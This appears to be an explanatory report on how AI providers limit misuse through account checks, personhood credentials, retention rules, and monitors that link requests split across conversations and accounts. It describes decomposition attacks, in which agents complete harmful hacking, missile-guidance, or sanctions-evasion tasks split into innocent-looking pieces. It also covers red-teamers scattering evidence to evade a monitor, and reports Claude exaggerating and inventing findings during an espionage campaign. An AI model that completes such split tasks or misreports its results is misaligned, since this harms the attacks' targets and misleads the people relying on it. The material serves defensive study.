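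Most of these companies used proxy resellers rather than opening accounts themselves. The resellers pass their customers' requests to an AI provider through accounts the provider believes are someone else's. Anthropic reported in February that one such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned. The network also mixed the copying traffic with requests from unrelated customers, which made the copying harder to detect.

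*America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes the trade, drawing on a profile by Zilan Qian for the newsletter ChinaTalk. Separate suppliers provide accounts, phone numbers and ways to pay. The customers include professors, students, programmers and hobbyists in China, who mostly want a good model they aren't allowed to buy. Companies that copy models are only some of the customers, and the resellers would probably stay in business without them.

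The controls on AI accounts have produced a discount, with Chinese customers able to pay 70% to 90% less than the official price. The limit on cold medicine had the opposite effect, producing a markup.

Part of the discount comes from cheating. Some resellers charge for a leading model but supply a cheaper one. Others use up the free credits given to new accounts, share one subscription among several people, or sell records of their customers' conversations to companies that train models. Anthropic says resellers also use stolen payment cards.

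Resellers also use stolen API keys, the secret codes that give a customer's software access to an account. Identity checks are nearly useless against this, because the account belongs to a real company that may have passed every check years ago. Anthropic's September report describes hackers who stole a key from one victim and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Their requests would have counted towards the victim's limit, and a large company's limit can be very high.

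Resellers also make usage counts harder to interpret, because many people may be using one account. Anthropic found one account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One of them spent about an hour drafting a grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The account's total usage would have been almost no help in working out what this customer was doing.

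Banning resellers' accounts has had only a brief effect. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave life scientists covert access to Claude in countries where the company doesn't offer it. The operator returned within days and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities. Resellers also supplied access to the fraudsters behind a network of fake dating apps, who used Claude to talk to at least 25,000 people in two weeks.

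This weakens the comparison with smurfing in one important way. A methamphetamine producer had to find and manage buyers, any of whom might talk, whereas somebody who wants ten AI accounts can rent access from a business that already has thousands. But planning a crime through a reseller is risky if the reseller saves and sells its customers' conversations.

### What a check adds to the price

The earlier formula for the cost of splitting, c/L per unit, needs one change for accounts. A smurf's purchase is over once the smurf leaves the shop, while an account keeps working until the provider closes it. If an account costs c, sends L requests a day and lasts D days, the accounts add this much to the cost of each request:

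c / (L × D)

Suppose a check raises the cost of an account to $30, and each account sends 860 requests a day. If accounts last a month, the check adds about a tenth of a cent per request, which is trivial compared with the three-cent price of a request. If the provider closes accounts after a day, the check adds about 3.5 cents and more than doubles the cost per request. If the provider also limits each account to 120 requests a day, the check adds 25 cents per request.

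The $30 is only an illustration, but the formula shows that usage limits, identity checks and fast detection multiply one another's effects, which is why each looks so weak alone. If accounts are cheap, people can get around the limit by opening more of them. If accounts survive for months, people rarely have to pass the identity check again, so it does little to stop them.

The formula also implies that someone who needs only twelve answers avoids the cost of extra accounts, because they pay for one account, once. For that person, the check matters mostly because it leaves a name on file. This might deter someone who expects a police investigation, so it would deter a fraudster more than it would a person who plans to die in an attack.

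### The checks in use

Anthropic changed its privacy policy, effective 8 July 2026, so that it could ask some users for a passport or driving licence, a selfie and a scan of their facial geometry. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the change applies to a small group of users whose accounts it has flagged but not banned, and gives them a way to appeal. By September Anthropic was saying that it can require users to verify their identity when it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and that it bans accounts that fail.

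Checking only suspicious accounts spares most customers, but it also limits how much the check can cost an organiser. When the provider flags an account, the organiser can either pass the check, at a cost of v, or abandon the account and open another, at a cost of c. A sensible organiser picks the cheaper. If the provider flags a share q of the accounts, the average cost per account is therefore

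c + q × min(v, c)

Suppose a new account costs $2, passing an identity check costs $30, and the provider checks only the one account in five that it flags. An organiser can replace each flagged account for $2 instead of passing the check, so the checks add an average of 40 cents per account. Checking everyone at sign-up would add the full $30. When accounts are this cheap, a request for a passport costs the organiser no more than a ban would. Innocent customers benefit from being offered the check, because they would otherwise lose their accounts.

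In April 2025, OpenAI introduced identity verification for organisations that wanted to use some of its most advanced models through the API. One person's document could verify only one organisation every 90 days, or about four a year. This is a usage limit on identities, somewhat similar to the pharmacies' shared log. Someone who wanted 3,500 verified organisations at once would need 3,500 documents.

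Since January 2026, OpenAI has also used software to estimate which ChatGPT users are under 18. Adults whom the software misjudges can prove their age with a selfie or a document. Age checks are a poor defence against extra accounts, since the same adult can pass them on any number of accounts. Both companies ask for more from people who want special access to their most sensitive capabilities.

None of these checks stops smurfing. Uren reports that suppliers in the Chinese market use fake documents to get past KYC checks, and if those fail, agents travel to low-income countries and recruit real people to complete the verification. These recruits are close to smurfs in the original sense, people who make small transactions for money launderers.

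This still helps the provider. Forged documents cost little to copy, while recruiting a person takes time, travel and money. If the provider recognises a document it has banned before, the organiser needs a new recruit after every ban, not just a new email address. How much this adds to the organiser's costs depends on what people charge for an hour of their time and the use of their face, which may not be much in a poor country.

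### Proposals to make checks compulsory

In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed know-your-customer (KYC) rules for cloud companies, which rent out computing power. The companies would have to verify each foreign customer's identity and collect their name, address, contact details, means of payment and IP addresses. They would also have to make sure their foreign resellers did the same, and tell the department when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

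The proposal was based on two presidential orders. Donald Trump signed one on identity checks in January 2021, and Joe Biden signed one on AI training in October 2023. Trump revoked Biden's order when he returned to office in January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule. The 2021 order stayed in place, so the government still had a legal basis for the identity checks.

The rule would probably have missed most of the misuse described here even if the department had finished it. It covered services on which customers can run software they choose, and someone who sends questions to Claude or ChatGPT isn't doing that. The most useful part for AI companies to copy is the duty to check resellers, though it would work only on those that disclose that they are resellers.

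The rule applied only to foreigners, but a company can't tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them, including Americans, for some information. A foreign organiser could also hire an American to open the account.

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim suggested a narrower scheme in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). Cloud companies would check only customers who rented enough computing power to train the most advanced models. Nearly everyone else would avoid the checks, and training on that scale is hard to hide. The scheme would not help against someone who needs only a few answers from a finished model. Customers could also stay under the threshold by structuring, dividing the work among several cloud companies.

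The agencies' September 2026 advisory only recommends measures. SecureWorld lists several ways to spot suspicious accounts, such as looking for new accounts that immediately reach maximum use. The agencies also want AI and cloud companies to share what they find, because no single company can see a whole campaign. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that the accused companies spread their requests over AI providers, cloud platforms and intermediaries. A strict check at one of these does little if another offers the same model with a looser check.

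### Privacy, breaches and people without papers

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and politics. An identity check can attach a verified name to those conversations, and a court or a hacker might later obtain the name and the conversations. Some people would stop discussing these subjects with chatbots, including people with good reasons for secrecy, such as a journalist's source or someone planning to leave a violent partner.

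The usual reply is that paying customers already give their names with their card details. This is partly fair, but it doesn't cover people who use free accounts, and a card number is much easier to replace than a face.

The collected documents may also leak. *Age Verification is an AI Cybersecurity Problem* (Kolas, 2026), an opinion piece against age-check laws, gives two examples. Hackers broke into a company working for the chat service Discord and exposed about 70,000 identity documents. In September 2026, a criminal website offered 153 million scans of US and Canadian driving licences, reportedly from the company IDScan.net. IDScan.net, which mainly checks people in person, has acknowledged that an outsider may have copied customer information.

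The Discord case is uncomfortably close to Anthropic's practice. Discord's users had submitted their documents to appeal after software wrongly judged them to be children. Anthropic also asks for documents from people its systems have flagged, sometimes wrongly.

PYMNTS's *Claude Users Could Face New ID Checks, Anthropic Says* (2026) describes Anthropic's safeguards. An outside firm, Persona, holds the documents and selfies, and Anthropic looks at them only when it needs to, for example in an appeal. Anthropic says it collects as little as possible and doesn't train models on the data. Keeping the documents separate from the conversations is sensible, because a thief would have to break into both companies to match them. But Discord had also used an outside firm, and the breach happened there.

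Leaks can weaken the checks themselves, because a stolen scan of a real licence makes it easier to create a false identity. The selfie is partly meant to prevent this, so the damage depends on how well the software can tell a live face from a fake.

Some people can't pass an identity check at all. The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official proof of identity, though most of them are probably not trying to buy API access. Some people who do have documents will also fail, because theirs have expired or come from a country the checking firm doesn't accept. Anthropic lets users try more than once, which helps if a photograph was blurred but not if the user has no accepted document.

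Excluding people can also make the checks less effective. The professors and students in China who buy from resellers are barred because of where they live, regardless of how they would use the model. Their money funds the account networks in which more dangerous customers can hide. Anthropic says it keeps Claude out of China for national security reasons, which may justify the ban. But the ban also creates a large market of mostly harmless people who have a reason to help defeat the identity check.

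### Proving uniqueness without a name

To enforce a limit, a provider only needs to know whether a customer already has an account. In *Personhood credentials* (2024), Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues proposed a way to check this without learning who the customer is.

An issuer, such as a government, checks that an applicant is a real person who has not applied before, and puts a credential containing a secret number on their phone. When the person signs up for a service, the phone combines the secret with the service's name to produce a tag:

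tag = F(secret, service)

F is a function that is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. A person always gets the same tag at a given service, so the service would immediately detect a second account. At another service the person gets a different tag, and the two companies can't match them. The phone also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the tag came from a valid credential without revealing the secret or the name.

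In principle, this gives a provider the trusted issuer that Douceur's result requires, without the provider seeing anyone's passport. The provider could count all of a person's requests under one tag, and a ban would also apply to any new account that person opened.

Kolas rightly objects that the issuer still has to check an identity document at the start, which leaves a store of documents to steal. But one well-protected issuer might be safer than dozens of companies each collecting their own scans, and many governments already hold the records. The software also has to be secure. The European Union has built an age-checking app on similar principles, and Paul Moore, a security consultant, claimed to have broken into a public version in under two minutes.

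The privacy also has a drawback. If the provider finds that someone has been planning an attack, it can close the account but can't tell the police whose it was. It can't warn another AI company about the person either, because the tags don't match between companies. For the same reason, somebody who splits a task between two companies looks like two different people.

People could also rent out their credentials. Requiring a credential would stop one person from opening thousands of accounts alone, so an organiser who wanted 3,500 accounts would need 3,500 people willing to rent out their credentials. Each person could do so only once per service, and would lose access to that service after a ban. The risk of a ban would deter many people who use AI every day. An organiser would therefore ask people who have never wanted an account, since the risk would deter far fewer of them.

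## Monitoring that connects separate requests

An identity check can show a provider which requests came from the same person, but the provider still has to work out whether those requests add up to a harmful task. A safeguard called a stateful monitor is meant to do this by assessing each request together with earlier ones. Researchers have built such monitors for single conversations, for all of one account's activity, and for many accounts at once. Monitors that cover more activity catch misuse that narrower ones miss, but they also have to sort through far more innocent material.

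### Why a filter needs memory

A harmless question may supply the last piece that someone needs for misuse. A filter that checks only that request can't distinguish a misuser from an honest customer who asks the same thing, so it answers both with the same probability. It can always refuse the misuser only if it always refuses the honest customer too.

*Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) proves that no filter of this type can be both perfectly safe and useful when such requests exist. Reading a fixed number of recent requests doesn't solve the problem in general, because the request that reveals the purpose may be older. A monitor needs a running record of the important facts from earlier requests.

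In the worst case, if 30 pieces matter, that record has to distinguish about a billion combinations that a user might hold. A list of 30 yes-or-no entries can represent any of them. Identifying the dangerous combinations is harder than storing the record, because someone who can only test combinations one at a time may need exponentially many tests.

Real filters aren't designed for perfect safety, so it matters how much worse they do on split tasks. Brown and colleagues, who ran the twelve-call experiment at the University of Pennsylvania, tested Llama Guard 3, a small filter from Meta. They measured its AUC, the chance that it gives a random harmful request a higher score than a random harmless one. Random guessing would score 0.5. The filter scored 0.71 on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a model into answering a forbidden question, and only 0.60 on the parts of split tasks.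 Training it on examples of exactly these attacks raised the scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

Agents have the same weakness. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a benchmark of split tasks, leading agents often refused a harmful task when given it whole, but much less often when given it in pieces.

### Within one conversation

The simplest stateful monitor rereads the conversation each time the user adds something. Yueh-Han, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*, assembled 4,634 tasks to test one. The tasks cover image generation, question answering and work done by AI agents, and each has a version split into harmless-looking steps. Splitting succeeded against GPT-4o 87% of the time on average.

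The researchers' monitor is a small, cheap model with a carefully written prompt, a defence they called "surprisingly easy". As each step arrives, it judges all the steps so far as a whole. It defended successfully 93% of the time, better than the newer Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini, while cutting costs by 90% and delay by 50%. It also remained effective when the researchers mixed in unrelated tasks.

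A later test at Oxford suggests that these conversations are easy to catch but hard to catch at the right moment. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, took 1,165 of the agent tasks, half of them harmful, and had a model write out the agent's replies and actions. In each harmful conversation they marked a "harm window", which runs from when the agent first commits to doing something harmful to when it carries out the user's overall goal.

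The table shows how four monitors performed when they could flag at most 10% of harmless conversations. The threshold may differ between the two columns because the researchers chose the best one for each.

| What the monitor does | Harmful conversations flagged | First flag inside the harm window |
|---|---|---|
| Judges only the agent's latest message | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| Reads everything, judges the purpose of the tasks together | 95.6% | 16.6% |
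| Reads everything, judges the agent's latest action | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Picks out key passages, then scores those | 93.2% | 49.5% |

Giving the monitor memory raised the share of conversations it caught by about 15 to 17 percentage points. The monitor without memory still did better than the theory might suggest, probably because the agent's own messages often revealed the task.

Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early. If the user is a misuser, an early flag is hardly a failure, since it stops the task before any harm. But the monitors often reacted to preparatory steps that did no direct harm, and honest users may take similar steps. In one of the 21 early flags that Pramod and colleagues inspected, nothing harmful had happened.

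They also tested conversations in which the agent refused as soon as the harmful step came up. On most models, monitors that judged the agent's actions flagged 28% to 48% of these. Those flags are false alarms for a safeguard that interrupts agents, but they might be useful leads for an investigator, since the user did ask for something harmful.

The timing figures are rough. AI raters marked where the harm began, and in a check of 40 conversations they agreed on the exact message only 67.5% of the time. Allowing flags up to four messages early raised the scores of five monitors by 14 to 27 points. The 10% false-alarm limit is probably the bigger problem for a provider, because it would permit 100,000 false alarms a day across a million harmless conversations. Pramod and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence that these monitors are ready for real traffic.

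Having a second model read every step is also slow and expensive. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a small detector that reads the main model's internal activity as that model processes each token. At a setting that flagged no more than 5% of harmless sessions in a calibration set, the detector caught 93.1% of the harmful passages in the paper's hacking tests. A monitor that used the large model Kimi K3 to read the text caught 72.7%. The detector ran on one extra chip and slowed the system's output by 0.6% with 64 users at once.

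It matters that the 5% applies to whole sessions. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags one harmless step in a thousand, and that these errors are independent. The average session among the 43 developers described earlier had about 82 model calls, so the chance of at least one false alarm in a session is

1 − 0.999^82 ≈ 8%

A rate that looks tiny for a single request can therefore interrupt one programming session in twelve.

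### Within one account

A misuser can simply start a new conversation for each piece. To catch that, the monitor has to follow the account.

Brown and colleagues first tried reading only a user's most recent requests, fewer than 100. This worked when about half of a misuser's requests were harmful, but did much worse when most were innocent, because the important ones were no longer among the most recent. So they built a monitor that keeps up to 30 of a user's most suspicious requests, however old. When a new request arrives, a model rereads the whole saved set and labels the user harmful or harmless.

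They tested it on simulated users with histories of 10 to 400 requests. Compared with judging requests one at a time, the collection raised the AUC from 0.76 to 0.79 with a small model trained for the purpose, and from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama 3 70B, a larger model without that training. The larger model seems to have been better at connecting the pieces, which suggests that today's much stronger models would do better. But false alarms rose sharply for every version when harmful requests made up a small share of a user's history.

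This test was hard in one respect, because the harmless users also asked about sensitive subjects. Their requests, which leading models almost always answer, were derived from a public test of hazardous knowledge. Most real customers don't ask about such subjects, so a monitor could rule them out more easily. The hard cases would be virologists and security researchers, the same people to whom counting refusals is unfair.

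Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, keep a different kind of record. Experts first list the parts that each type of attack requires. After each session, a model reads the AI's answers and ticks off any listed part that they supplied. The system never removes a tick, so the user's record after n sessions is

record = session 1 OR session 2 OR … OR session n

The monitor flags a user once the answers on their record cover a set share of the pieces listed for any one attack. The user's stated reasons don't count, because people can lie about them, whereas the record shows what they actually received.

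The test had 336 cases, a mixture of attacks and harmless activity.

| What the monitor judges | Attacks found | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 44.6% | 96.2% |
| The 20 most suspicious messages from all sessions | 72.0% | 94.5% |
| A running list of parts (Magnet) | 75.0% | About 95% |

The last figure is calculated from the combined score that Isak and Dressman report. Most of the improvement came from looking across sessions at all, and the running list scored only three points higher than the 20 messages. The list's advantage was larger in a test where attackers tried to crowd out the evidence. The message-based monitor's detection rate fell from 59% to as little as 43%, while Magnet's stayed between 62% and 73%.

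Magnet comes close to what the National Academies committee wanted for explosives, a way to spot people who buy different chemicals from different sellers. It shares the drawback of the chemical lists, because it can find only attacks that an expert has already broken down into parts. Permanent ticks may also make loyal customers look more suspicious the longer they stay, since a web developer could collect most of the parts of a fraudulent website over a few years of ordinary work.

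Both monitors rely on a misuser keeping to one account. Brown and colleagues reply that switching accounts costs money and may itself look odd, but the markets described earlier suggest the cost is often small.

### Across accounts

Brown later worked with a partly different team on a monitor that compares requests from every account. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-step process.

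First, an ordinary monitor reads the new request and the conversation so far, and gives the request a suspicion score between 0 and 1. Second, another model turns the text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.

Third, the system assigns the request to a cluster, a group of similar requests from any account. Each cluster has a centre, roughly the average of its members' embeddings. The system adds the request to the cluster whose centre is closest to the new embedding, or starts a new cluster if the closest centre is too different. The method is fast enough for live use because the system compares each request with a limited number of centres instead of with every earlier conversation.

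The fourth step is escalation. The system sends a request for closer review if its own score is high, or if its cluster has built up enough evidence. For the second test, it adds up the k highest scores in the cluster and checks whether

s₁ + s₂ + … + s_k > θ

where θ is a threshold that the researchers set using separate data. They also require k earlier requests above a minimum score, so one alarming request can't condemn a whole cluster. Six requests that each score 0.5 might pass the ordinary monitor one by one and still trigger a review together.

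Finally, a language model reads the new request alongside the most suspicious earlier ones and either allows or refuses it. Its instructions give more weight to a pattern across several sessions than to repetition within one. Few requests reach this step, so the system adds almost no delay for about 99% of traffic.

To test the monitor, the researchers built an attack in which a weaker model divided hacking exercises among several copies of GPT-5.2, each given only its own part. The weaker model solved none of the exercises alone and 37% to 40% of them with this help. At modest false-alarm rates, an ordinary monitor nearly always caught tasks split within a single conversation, but only about 20% of tasks split across separate conversations.

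The researchers then hid 50 such attacks, which they call campaigns, among harmless conversations about coding and web browsing. They repeated the test five times with different harmless conversations.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Cross-account | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
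| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Cross-account | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Cross-account | 85.0% | 4.30% |

At a ratio of 100 to 1, the cross-account monitor caught about one more campaign in every nine or ten for the same number of false alarms. It could also catch 85% of campaigns with fewer than half as many false alarms. It was quicker too, taking about 25 harmful steps to detect a campaign at the slow end of the range, compared with 37 for a standard monitor that caught fewer campaigns.

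A campaign counts as "caught" here as soon as the monitor refuses one of its harmful requests, which is a generous definition. The attacker may already have most of the answers by then, or may get the missing one some other way. But both monitors ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from April 2025, and a stronger model would probably make fewer mistakes.

Clustering shows which requests resemble one another, but not whether one person or ten strangers sent them. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* argues that a monitor's success depends on access to the whole history over which people share answers.

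### What 1.47% means at scale

A false-alarm rate of 1.47% sounds low. If people hold a million harmless conversations with a model each day, the monitor would wrongly refuse something in

1,000,000 × 0.0147 = 14,700

of them. At the ratio used in the test, those million conversations would come with 10,000 harmful ones, which is probably far more misuse than any large provider faces. As with reports of suspicious chemical purchases, the rarer the misuse, the smaller the share of flags that are right:

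share of flags that are right = r × H / (r × H + f × B)

Here r is the share of campaigns caught, H the number of campaigns, f the false-alarm rate and B the number of harmless conversations. Suppose ten campaigns are under way that day and the monitor catches 65.8% of them. It would then catch between six and seven campaigns and refuse 14,700 harmless conversations, or about 2,200 false alarms for each campaign caught. For one flag in ten to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 250 times lower.

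If anything, this calculation overestimates the monitor's performance, because its advantage over a standard monitor shrank as the ratio of harmless traffic to misuse rose from 10:1 to 100:1. Nobody has published results for a ratio near a million to ten.

Individual customers would also notice the false alarms. A developer who starts five conversations each working day has about 100 a month. If false alarms were random, the chance of at least one in that month would be 1 − 0.9853^100, or about 77%. In practice, they would probably fall mostly on a smaller group of people who work in computer security. The test used a deliberately strict policy that banned the kind of hacking exercises students use for practice, and the judge's instructions include a warning that it may block legitimate defensive work.

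A provider could use the monitor to choose cases for investigation instead of refusing requests automatically. If a reviewer needed five minutes for each flag, 14,700 flags would take 1,225 hours, or a day's work for about 153 people. A large company could afford that. But a review that takes hours loses much of the benefit of a live monitor, because an automated attack can get far in that time.

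The best approach is probably a middle one, in which the provider could immediately refuse the few requests with the strongest evidence of misuse and send the rest to a slower, more capable model before any person sees them. Each stage would need its own test, because the second model would correct few of the first model's mistakes if it tended to make the same ones.

### Two months of attacks on the monitor

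Brown and colleagues also let six people attack successive versions of the monitor for two months. The testers could see its scores and how it grouped their requests, which a real attacker normally can't see. They made more than 100,000 attempts in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user IDs.

The researchers found that evidence from a single campaign could be scattered over neighbouring clusters, so that none of them reached the threshold quickly. They also found that ambiguous requests stayed in a cluster's memory too long, which raised suspicion of later, harmless ones. They changed the system to compare each request with several related clusters, remove duplicates, and show the judge only the most suspicious material.

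Unexpectedly, the monitor in the exercise also got better at catching ordinary jailbreaks as related attempts built up across sessions, even when the attacker changed user ID, because people tend to reuse what they have already tried. It caught all 29 sessions in which attackers split a task within one conversation, and 82% of the 644 in which they tried to mislead the monitor itself.

The remaining 18% is a lot if an attacker can keep trying, and Brown and colleagues accept that someone who works hard enough can still hide evidence and complete part of a task. But each failed attempt may add to the evidence in a cluster, so this monitor may be more likely to flag an attacker's tenth account than the first. A usage limit gives the attacker a fresh allowance with every new account.

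### Three campaigns that Anthropic found

Experiments can measure how many planted attacks a monitor catches, while real cases show whether a company catches people in time. But the known real cases include only those the company eventually found.

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that it attributes to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the operation had about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group's software divided each break-in into small technical jobs that each looked legitimate on its own and gave them to separate instances of Claude. The AI did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work.

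Anthropic says the operation's sustained activity eventually triggered detection. No single request revealed it, and Brown and colleagues describe the company as piecing together evidence from separate sessions. Anthropic then investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it found them and warning the affected organisations.

The bans came too late for a handful of the targets, because the spies had already got in. The other targets may have escaped because of the bans, or because the attacks on them would have failed anyway. Claude often exaggerated what it had found and sometimes invented results, so the spies had to check its work.

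The operation ran at several requests a second, which is still far below the request limits that Anthropic now publishes.

The second case comes from Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, giving several instances different roles, as in a small engineering team. The group divided the work between sessions so that no single session revealed the full purpose. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests and let others through.

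By the time Anthropic banned the group, its members had test-fired a guided rocket. The test apparently failed, and within hours the group went back to Claude to ask why. Anthropic has no evidence that the group ever produced a working weapon, so the ban may have come before the worst harm. But the group had already received a lot of help and had built its own simulation tools, which ran without Claude and could still be used after the ban.

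The requests in the third case are the least alarming. A procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to help buy goods with both civilian and military uses, probably for the Russian government and defence companies. Much of the work was asking suppliers for prices, drafting tender documents and looking up distributors. Anthropic calls such requests "individually mundane", and honest purchasing departments send the same ones every day.

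The manager also had Claude write briefings to a director that openly described the plan as a way around European trade controls. A monitor would have found almost no evidence of this purpose in the price requests alone, but connecting them to the briefings would have revealed something close to a confession. At one point the manager asked Claude to change the recipient on an order described as already shipped, so at least some of the goods had probably left the supplier before the ban.

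In all three cases, the company acted after some of the harm or help had already occurred, and probably before the rest. Acting at that point is much better than not acting at all, particularly against long projects, but it would be much less useful against a person who needs only twelve answers and never returns.

Linking accounts can also make evidence of misuse harder to find. The same report describes a group in Russia that was building software for attack drones and held nine accounts. Eight of them contained only ordinary freelance work, so pooling all nine would have given a monitor more harmless material to check and little more evidence.

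### Keeping the requests

A monitor can't connect requests that the provider has already deleted. Many business customers have zero data retention, which means the provider keeps no prompts or answers after processing them. Hospitals, law firms and banks have good reason to want this, since some have strict rules about who may see their clients' information.

Misusers have also used zero data retention. The platform that gave life scientists covert access to Claude ran their requests through a service that kept no data, which Anthropic says hid the content. After the ban, the platform's users kept reaching Claude through partners that also offered zero data retention.

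Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required conversations with its most capable models to be stored for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that this is because some attacks become visible only across many requests. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain circumstances, such as after an automated flag. A log that the reviewers can't alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

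Thirty days is a compromise. La Malfa and colleagues proved that any fixed window has a weakness, because the important request may be older than the window. A provider could delete the text and keep only a short summary, such as Magnet's ticks. The summary would take up very little space, but it would list the dangerous abilities that each named customer has supposedly acquired, and customers might not want a company to hold that list or a hacker to steal it.

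Many companies objected to the 30-day rule. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes an alternative that Anthropic announced in September after talking to more than 100 of them. Customers can keep the records in cloud storage they control, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's software scans the records for patterns and sends any flags to the customer, whose staff review them. Anthropic planned to introduce this in phases from autumn 2026. Until it is ready, Anthropic is letting eligible customers use its Fable models with zero retention in their own internal software.

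In August, OpenAI also previewed Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for patterns across related interactions. OpenAI's existing safeguards for customers with zero data retention judged each interaction separately, according to its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that the new system would send OpenAI a narrowly defined warning signal without revealing the prompts or answers. Customers who combine it with zero retention must set up storage they control, and OpenAI reserves the right to withhold zero retention for particular models.

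These designs suit a bank that worries about a stolen API key or a dishonest employee, because the bank wants to catch the culprit as much as the provider does. But if only the customer sees the flags, a dishonest customer can ignore them. The designs' effectiveness therefore depends a good deal on which customers the provider accepts. Anthropic developed its version with large, well-known companies, which are easy to identify and have a lot to lose.

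Separate storage also makes it harder to compare activity across customers. A monitor inside a bank's cloud can connect activity across the bank's accounts, but it can't detect a task split between two companies unless some information leaves both. A narrow warning signal might be enough if it described the kind of activity as well as its seriousness, though adding detail would make the arrangement less private.

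## What monitoring can achieve when accounts cannot be linked

A monitor that compares accounts relies on the pieces of an attack having something in common, such as similar wording. An attacker who sends every piece from a new account, on a different subject, may leave no such link. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, by researchers at Johns Hopkins University, calculates how well the best possible monitor could do in that situation. The result depends largely on whether the provider recognises the harmless customers who ask for the same things as the attacker. It can stop a one-off attack with little disruption to them if they are regulars, but if they are strangers too, it has to refuse more than one in six of those requests.

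### Who asked and who has the answers

A provider groups requests by what it can observe, such as the account, the timing or the network route. The Johns Hopkins researchers call each such group a linkable group. Whether the requests do harm depends on who ends up with the answers, and the researchers call a party that pools its answers an access coalition. One person with ten accounts is a single coalition that may look like ten unrelated customers, while a reseller's account can be a single linkable group containing a dozen coalitions.

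Suppose a harmful task needs three answers, A, B and C, and a provider receives one request for each from three new accounts. One person may have opened all three accounts and now have everything the task needs, or three strangers may each have asked for an ordinary reason and will see only one answer. The provider's records of the wording, accounts and times are identical in both cases.

A monitor works from those records, so it has to treat both cases alike. If it allows all three requests, it has either missed an attack or correctly served three customers. If it blocks C, it has either stopped an attack or turned away an innocent person. It can't check afterwards which was true, because the pooling happens on somebody else's computer.

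A more capable monitor has the same problem. It could summarise the requests, score them for suspicion or study the answers before releasing them, but it would be using the same records, so it would get the same results in both cases.

The proof is short because the assumption already implies most of the result. Real attackers often leave clues, such as requests that arrive seconds apart. The researchers let the defender use any clue in the records, but they wanted to know what a defender can still do when there are none.

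### The price of stopping one attempt

The researchers gave a hypothetical defender almost every advantage. It remembers every request, has unlimited computing power, and knows which piece of which harmful task each request would supply, but it doesn't know who pools the answers. The attacker gets only one try at each piece.

An attacker who needs every piece fails if one is missing, so the defender should concentrate on whichever piece the fewest harmless customers want. Suppose the attacker and four harmless customers each request that piece. The defender can't tell the five requests apart, so to be certain of stopping the attacker it must block all five, four of them wrongly. If it instead tossed a coin and blocked all five only on heads, it would stop the attack half the time and wrongly block two requests on average instead of four.

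The same reasoning works for many tasks at once. Let D be the number of harmless requests the defender would have to block to stop every task, and B the number it accepts blocking on average. It can then afford to stop the attacks with probability B/D, so the chance that an attack succeeds is

chance of success = max(0, 1 − B/D)

The "max" is there only to keep the result from going below zero when B is larger than D. No other plan does better, because at least as many harmless customers want any other piece the defender could block.

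To test this, the researchers built 91 harmful programming tasks that together need 365 operations, meaning separate pieces of working code. In the simplest version, one harmless customer asks for each operation. The defender has to block one operation per task, so D is 91, and stopping every attack means wrongly blocking

91 / 365 = 24.9%

of the matching harmless requests, the ones that ask for the same operations as an attack. If the provider will accept only 1%, B is 3.65, and attacks succeed 1 − 3.65/91 = 96% of the time.

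### Regulars and strangers

The researchers also assembled a larger set of 11,393 matching harmless requests, with between 10 and 53 for each operation. The defender can now refuse fewer harmless requests by blocking the operation in each task that the fewest customers want. Stopping every attack then means refusing 1,998 harmless requests, or 17.5% of the set. This figure assumes that each harmless customer arrives through a new account, just as the attacker does.

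Now suppose that all the harmless requests for an operation come from one group that the provider can recognise, such as the engineers at a software company, while the attacker still uses a new account. The defender can choose one operation per task, block the first request for it from any newcomer, and let known customers through. Each company loses only one request, when it first appears. In total, the defender wrongly blocks 91 of 11,393 requests (0.8%), and a single attempt by the attacker never succeeds.

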